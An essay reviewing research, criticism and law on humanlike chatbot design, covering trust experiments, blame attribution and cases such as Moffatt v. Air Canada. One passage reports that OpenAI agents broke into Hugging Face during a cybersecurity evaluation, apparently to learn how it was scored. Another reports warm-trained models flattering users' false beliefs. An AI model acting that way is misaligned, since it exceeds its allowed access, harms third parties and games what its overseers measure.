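Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues tested a working chatbot in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025). They did the research at Google, which sells a chatbot. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, about everyday matters such as food. On a rating scale, 75 per cent scored it as conscious. But when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, while 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation. The rating question itself may have prompted many of the high scores, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that find widespread belief in conscious chatbots.

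In the second study, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of a chatbot. The most humanlike had a local first name, a human emoji, an informal tone, a variable response speed and instructions to show warmth and ask follow-up questions. The plainest had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. On a five-point scale, people rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest. They also engaged with it more, by 0.25 standard deviations, but it also wrote longer messages, which may have prompted longer replies.

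Their trust, however, did not change. In a game with real payoffs, people decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the two groups entrusted practically the same amount (d = 0.002). The team could statistically rule out a difference as large as d = 0.2. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence did not change either. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions, and Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that had the humanlike styling without the warmth, but these differences are tentative because only about 100 people per country tried each version.

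This is good evidence against the idea that humanlike features raise trust everywhere, but participants only made small talk for a few minutes. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that people asking about a tumor or a mortgage might respond differently. Even the plainest version of the chatbot wrote fluently, and Bender argues that fluent text alone leads readers to assume an accountable author. If she is right, this would have affected both groups, and comparing them could not detect it.

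Research on children gives that possibility some support. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, found ten studies in which children strongly anthropomorphized characters that looked nothing like people, including a tree, an emu and a lagoon, because the characters responded coherently. Replacing a human face with a robot icon may therefore achieve little if the conversation stays the same. Nass and Reeves found much the same with adults and plain text in the 1990s.

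Other work finds that humanlike cues have small effects and sometimes reduce users' liking and trust. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein that found a small positive effect on users' social responses, a broad category that includes trust, rapport and mood. *CompanionSim* (2026) examined individual chatbot behaviors in a US sample. Users liked and trusted the chatbot less when it claimed to have a relationship with them. When it reminded them that it was an AI, they also liked it less and had less confidence in its competence.

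### Over-reliance and accuracy

A change in trust is not in itself good or bad. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to know when the system is wrong and see whether people follow it anyway. Sunnie Kim and colleagues did this in a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people, most of them helped by a fictitious AI search engine that was sometimes wrong, answered medical questions. People agreed with the system less often and got more questions right when its answers opened with a first-person hedge like the one in the title. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

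A blanket rule against the word "I" would therefore have excluded a wording that reduced over-reliance. The experiment shows that a humanlike cue can make people more careful, but it does not establish that the first-person hedge is better than the impersonal one, because the difference between their effects could be due to chance.

In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported that training five language models to give warmer, more empathetic replies made them less accurate. On tasks such as factual and medical questions, the warm versions had error rates roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They also agreed with users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user's message expressed sadness.

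That test involved no users, but it affects how to interpret the null results on trust. If a warm chatbot is less accurate than a plain one and people trust the two equally, they will over-rely on the warm one more. Critics have mostly argued that humanlike design makes people overrate a system, but in this test it made the system less accurate. Developers may be able to avoid the trade-off by rewarding warmth and accuracy together. However, the warm models still did well on standard benchmarks, so a company could easily miss the problem.

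### Loneliness and dependence

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported the main randomized evidence on wellbeing, from a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Voice users initially seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, particularly those with the neutral voice. These results do not support the prediction that a more humanlike voice does more harm.

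Across all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This does not prove that the chatbot harmed them, because participants largely chose how long to use it, and lonely people may have chosen to use it longer. The trial also compared chatbots only with one another, so it cannot show whether participants would have been better off without one.

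### Why companies build humanlike chatbots

The companies defend humanlike design partly by pointing to how the models learn. Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, told Kashmir Hill of the New York Times for *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use 'I'?* (2025) that models train on a vast amount of writing by and about humans, and so "have a better model of what it is to be a human" than of what it is to be a tool. She regards "I" as the way anything that speaks refers to itself. In *All Too Human?* (2024), Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind also trace some humanlike expressions to the training text, though names and voices are deliberate choices. The training text helps explain why models talk like humans, but it is a weaker reason to keep them doing so, since developers already train them out of many other habits.

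Askell's other argument is that tools can be unsafe because they have no judgment and may not push back against a dangerous request. As she put it, "Your spanner's never like, 'This shouldn't be built'". She wants Claude to be humanlike enough to discuss its limits and explain its refusals. But software can refuse without a character. Shneiderman reworded a refusal to say that "GPT-4 has been designed by OpenAI so that it does not respond" to such requests, which also names the responsible company. Askell's argument is stronger if training a model to have a good character makes it behave better in situations its developers did not foresee. That would be a reason to train for character, but a company could still give the model a plain manner with users.

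Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, wrote in a 2025 essay that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without appearing to have an inner life. It could say that it was doing well, because constant reminders that it has no feelings become distracting, but it should not have a fictional backstory. But when Hill's eight-year-old daughter asked ChatGPT about its favorite food, it said pizza, which it called "perfect for sharing with friends". Claude and Gemini answered the same question with caveats about having no real experience of food.

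Humanlike design also has commercial appeal. Lionel Robert, who studies robotics at the University of Michigan, told Hill that dependence is a problem but "it's good for business", and he expected a robot that jokes and smiles to outsell a plain one. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 76 per cent of participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike chatbot.

Critics object to different features. Shneiderman told Hill that a chatbot with favorite things is "a deceit". Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT who worked with Weizenbaum, said the problem is a design that performs empathy, not the word "I". The experiments fit her view better than a general objection to the first person, since "I" helped in the hedging study and warmth was associated with more errors.

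### Alternatives to the humanlike chatbot

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, recommend replacing general-purpose chatbots with tools for particular tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. They argue that a chatbot tends to give one confident answer, while a search engine lists several sources for the user to compare, and that a spreadsheet shows its assumptions in its formulas, while a chatbot merges the intermediate steps into finished prose. These are good points about conversation as an interface, but they would apply equally to a chatbot that has no name and doesn't say "I". A tool that does one job also lacks a chatbot's main attraction, which is that people can ask it about nearly anything.

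In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) propose keeping the language model but changing the metaphor used to present it. At one end of their spectrum, the interface shows users how the model works, for instance with animations that reveal part of the process during the pause before a reply. At the other end, it exaggerates the human likeness until users feel uneasy and start to think about what they are using. Their examples of existing work include a music generator housed in a boombox and a physical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder, named after Bender's phrase "stochastic parrot".

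Neither paper includes a user study comparing its proposal with an ordinary chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues argue from other people's research, and So and colleagues call their proposal a "design provocation". A direct test would run the same model in a chat window and in one of the proposed alternatives, include some wrong answers, and count how many people accept them in each. The best-supported idea in the two papers, and the least radical, is to show people several responses to the same prompt. Earlier research cited by So and colleagues found that this encouraged critical thinking and reduced over-reliance, and an ordinary chatbot could do it while still using the word "I".

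## The AI Con and the dispute over who is responsible for chatbot output

Besides humanlike design, the critics object to humanlike descriptions of software, especially the term "artificial intelligence". In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that the term is a marketing label for various kinds of ordinary automation. In their view, it leads people to expect understanding and intentions from software that has neither, which helps companies replace human services with cheaper substitutes.

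Bender and Hanna also think the label hides people, including the data workers in Bender's earlier argument, the artists whose work companies used for training, and the employees who have to check the output without extra pay. They expect automation to make jobs worse more often than it eliminates them. They think people who promise a golden age and people who warn of extinction both mistakenly treat AI as a single force that acts by itself. They advise asking what task a system automates and why, and refusing it if the evidence is poor.

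A 2023 case illustrates the argument. Shortly after its helpline staff voted to unionize, the US National Eating Disorders Association announced that it would close the helpline and promoted a chatbot called Tessa. Tessa then gave users dieting advice, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. Cass, the company that ran the software, had added a text-generating feature to a program built on prewritten replies, and the association said nobody had told it about the change. A headline could truthfully blame Tessa while leaving out what Cass had done.

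The Guardian praised the book's myth-busting, but Jerry Lawson, writing for the legal research site LLRX, thought it was too polemical, lacked technical detail, was too ready to choose "snark over substance" and gave little attention to the technology's benefits. This last complaint has become stronger since 2025, because "ordinary automation" is a poor description of a system that can prove a long-open conjecture. But the book's argument about hidden people doesn't depend on the products being bad, since a company can also hide behind an excellent system.

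In 1956, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence", as the linguistics blog Language Log recalled in August 2026. The same post includes the abstract of a paper by Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni, who describe a habit they call "glosslighting". A speaker uses a word such as "agent" or "hallucination" for its everyday associations, then falls back on a narrow technical definition when somebody objects. This charge is more careful than calling AI a con, because the technical definition may be sound.

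### How a sentence can leave out the company

Part of the argument about responsibility concerns grammar. Bender and Inie give the example "AI systems need more and more power every year". This sentence leaves readers with only the software to object to, because it doesn't mention the companies that decide how many data centers to build and what to run in them.

Wording of this kind can affect how much people blame each other. In an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, some participants read that a Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" and set fire to a tablecloth, while others read that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Another team later replicated the result.

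Shneiderman applies the same idea to a chatbot's own words by rewording a GPT-4 refusal. The original, "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request", presents GPT-4 as an "I" that regrets being unable to help. His version says that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond, which removes the regret and the inability and attributes the refusal to the company's choice. A user who thinks the refusal is wrong then knows to complain to OpenAI. In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, Shneiderman adds that the people and organizations who design such tools are legally responsible for what the tools do.

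However, the rewording may overstate how much OpenAI intended. Developers train a model on examples rather than writing a rule for every refusal, so a model sometimes refuses harmless requests that nobody meant it to refuse. OpenAI would still be responsible for such a mistake, but it wouldn't have designed the model to make it.

### The 2026 vocabulary

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Bender extended the approach to public writing in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (2026). They sorted the humanlike descriptions in scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts into eight categories, which the blogger Mirjam Glessmer summarizes. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, a newsletter Bender and Inie published in June 2026, offers substitutes. The table gives an example for each category, mostly from the newsletter.

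| Category | Humanlike description | Suggested substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| Products of cognition | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles to do something | none, since computers have no emotions to describe |
| Communication | chatbot | conversation simulator |
| Agent | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
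| Human role analogy | tutor, co-creator | a description of what the tool does |
| Names and pronouns | Claude | Anthropic's conversation simulator |
| Biological metaphor | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

Some of these substitutes are clearly improvements. "The students used ChatGPT" is shorter than most alternatives and makes clear that the students acted. But several others stop attributing a human quality to the machine without mentioning the people involved. "Data is used in setting model weights" leaves out the company just as "the model consumes data" does. "Undesirable output", the substitute for "hallucination", doesn't identify anyone either, and it is vaguer because it would also cover an insult or a reply in the wrong language.

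The substitute for "AI agent" is the weakest. Bender and Inie suggest "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because they enjoy the acronym, and they invite better ideas. Buyers need to know that the software may choose and carry out many steps after a single instruction, and "agent" conveys this. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) acknowledges that the word also has an older technical sense, a system that selects actions in an environment to optimize a measure of performance. A "software manipulator" could be a script that repeats the same three clicks. "Unverified" doesn't describe a kind of software, because an agent is still an agent after thorough testing.

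Talk of goals can also help people predict behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that treating something as if it had beliefs and goals is often the best way to do so. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. An engineer who knows this can guess what such agents will look for next. Bender and Inie would replace "goal" with "success condition", but that term normally means the target the developers set, and the agents were pursuing something else.

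A writer can still name the company. "OpenAI was testing agents that broke into Hugging Face" keeps the informative word and includes the responsible party. Brookings similarly recommends that laws specify which contractor deploys a face-matching algorithm, who developed it and what thresholds apply, rather than say that "AI verifies identity". It also recommends that laws use the word "decide" only for people and institutions.

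In *Désanthropomorphiser l'IA*, Guillaud (2026) finds the new vocabulary stimulating but not so simple to put into practice, and suggests that changing how chatbots talk may be easier than changing everyone's habits.

### Does a humanlike machine take the blame?

Petersen and Almor (2025) tested the grammatical claim in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They used a story in which a program called Dr. A.I. gives dangerous health advice and many patients end up in the hospital. One version made the program the subject of active verbs, and the other described it as an instrument. The 122 students in the final sample rated how responsible the program, the company and the patients were on a scale up to 100.

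The average ratings did not differ between the two versions. Overall, the average was 70 for the company, 49 for the program and 43 for the patients. Petersen and Almor then fitted regression models, which suit such unevenly distributed ratings better, and kept the best-fitting ones. In these models, students who read the active version held the company less responsible, especially if they had more experience with AI. The effect was barely significant and depended on the choice of regression model, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

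In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) varied the AI's personality. In one experiment, 101 people read about a video company whose AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. Some of them read that the AI was named Tony, could make intentional decisions and was "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar". Participants divided 100 points of responsibility among the parties. Tony received 10.2 points and the nameless AI 5.8, while the company received 23.2 points when the AI was Tony and 29.5 when it was nameless. The drop for the company was barely significant (p = .045) on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about .09.

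In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party's blame separately on a seven-point scale. The AI again received more blame when it was described as humanlike (3.0 against 2.4). The company's rating was also slightly higher in that case (6.0 against 5.6), though the difference was not significant. So describing the AI as humanlike lowered the company's blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total among the parties. American juries often divide fault this way, using percentages.

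In a larger study, *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*, Mello and colleagues had 430 people read about a home assistant. Participants blamed the AI more when it was described as humanlike. Those who held the AI more responsible also held its maker less responsible (r = -0.68). This correlation is strong, but it compares people rather than designs, so it does not establish that the humanlike version shifted responsibility away from the maker. In a separate experiment with 309 people, humanlike language in a working chatbot raised trust on every measure, apparently because the chatbot seemed emotionally attuned to participants. This conflicts with the null result from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' trust game, and suggests that the effect of warmth depends on the conversation.

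An AI's autonomy may affect how much people blame it more than how human it seems. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants that an AI had hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. A further experiment mentioned the developer, which participants saw as a major cause. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's causal rating but left the AI's much the same. People can therefore blame both the AI and its developer, at least when the developer is mentioned.

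In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide legal fault for accidents involving AI. Of those analyzed, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. One juror gave an AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting a business's data and saw no separate fault in the company that deployed it, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". But jurors who saw more of a mind in everyday AI systems were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI (the correlations were about 0.1). This counts against the critics' explanation, because people evidently blame software for reasons other than seeing a mind in it.

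The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three of them had originally given the victim 10 per cent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. They then made different choices:

- One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, for a division of 10, 55 and 35.
- Another scaled everyone up in proportion, to 12, 47 and 41.
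- The last gave 25, 30 and 45, so the deployer ended up with less fault than before, and the victim with much more.

The usual rule subtracts the victim's own share of the fault, so for a loss of $100,000, the last division would cut the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000. Under a stricter rule, called contributory negligence, a victim with any fault receives nothing.

The deployer did not take on the AI's full share of fault in 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, but that figure assumes the deployer should take all of it. Proportional scaling is the fairer comparison, and by that measure fault moved to the victim or the user in 27 per cent of those cases. Some of that may be noise, because people rarely give identical numbers twice and no group repeated the task with the AI still on the list. Still, the result adds a point to the critics' account, which is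 that correcting the mistake of blaming a machine doesn't automatically shift the blame to its maker.

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that people's anger at AI can be useful, even though no AI can be responsible. Someone who complains, "I couldn't change what it decided," has identified a process that took authority away from the staff. That seems right, as long as an investigator then finds out who designed the process.

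### Whether companies can blame the software in court

The best-known attempt to disclaim responsibility for a chatbot's output failed. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for bereaved travelers. It wrongly replied that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, and the airline refused to pay. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, for which the airline was responsible, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.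 The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault.

Calling the chatbot an employee would not have helped Air Canada. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an employer generally takes on an employee's entire share of the liability. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19 per cent of the liability to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer, and the court added the two shares together. Comparing software to a person can therefore strengthen a company's responsibility for it, which the critics tend to overlook.

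In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had become emotionally dependent on one of the app's chatbots. The company's main defense was that the First Amendment protected the output as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge Anne Conway declined to accept this at that early stage, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those that treated the app as a defective product. Her unflattering description of the output, which is close to Bender's description of a stochastic parrot, helped the family. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict on liability.

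Companies more often blame people. When the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company's answer in November 2025 cited his "misuse" of ChatGPT. In a case that Killoran and Park describe, families accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of letting an algorithm deny care to elderly patients. UnitedHealth replies that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. Its defense presents people as the actors, as the critics recommend, but such wording can still name the wrong people. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* makes a related point about the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which leaves the checking to users.

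California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may test how courts treat software that acts with little supervision. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). On this theory, OpenAI's responsibility depends on what it did before the agents started.

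A California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026 and bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, the excuse that worries the critics most. Defendants can still dispute causation or blame another person, as companies do in practice. Utah adopted a narrower rule for consumer protection cases in 2024. The European Union will go further for products released after December 9, 2026, when new liability rules will let people claim for defective software without proving negligence.

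Laws on humanlike chatbots mostly require disclosure. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to software. Injured users can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure and regular reminders for all users.

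Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, doubts that disclosure is enough, since most people already know they are not talking to a human and feel a connection anyway. Luria would rather companies removed the signs of personality from their chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in December 2025 that come closer to this. They would require reminders, including one after two hours of continuous use, and would ban making users' dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal.
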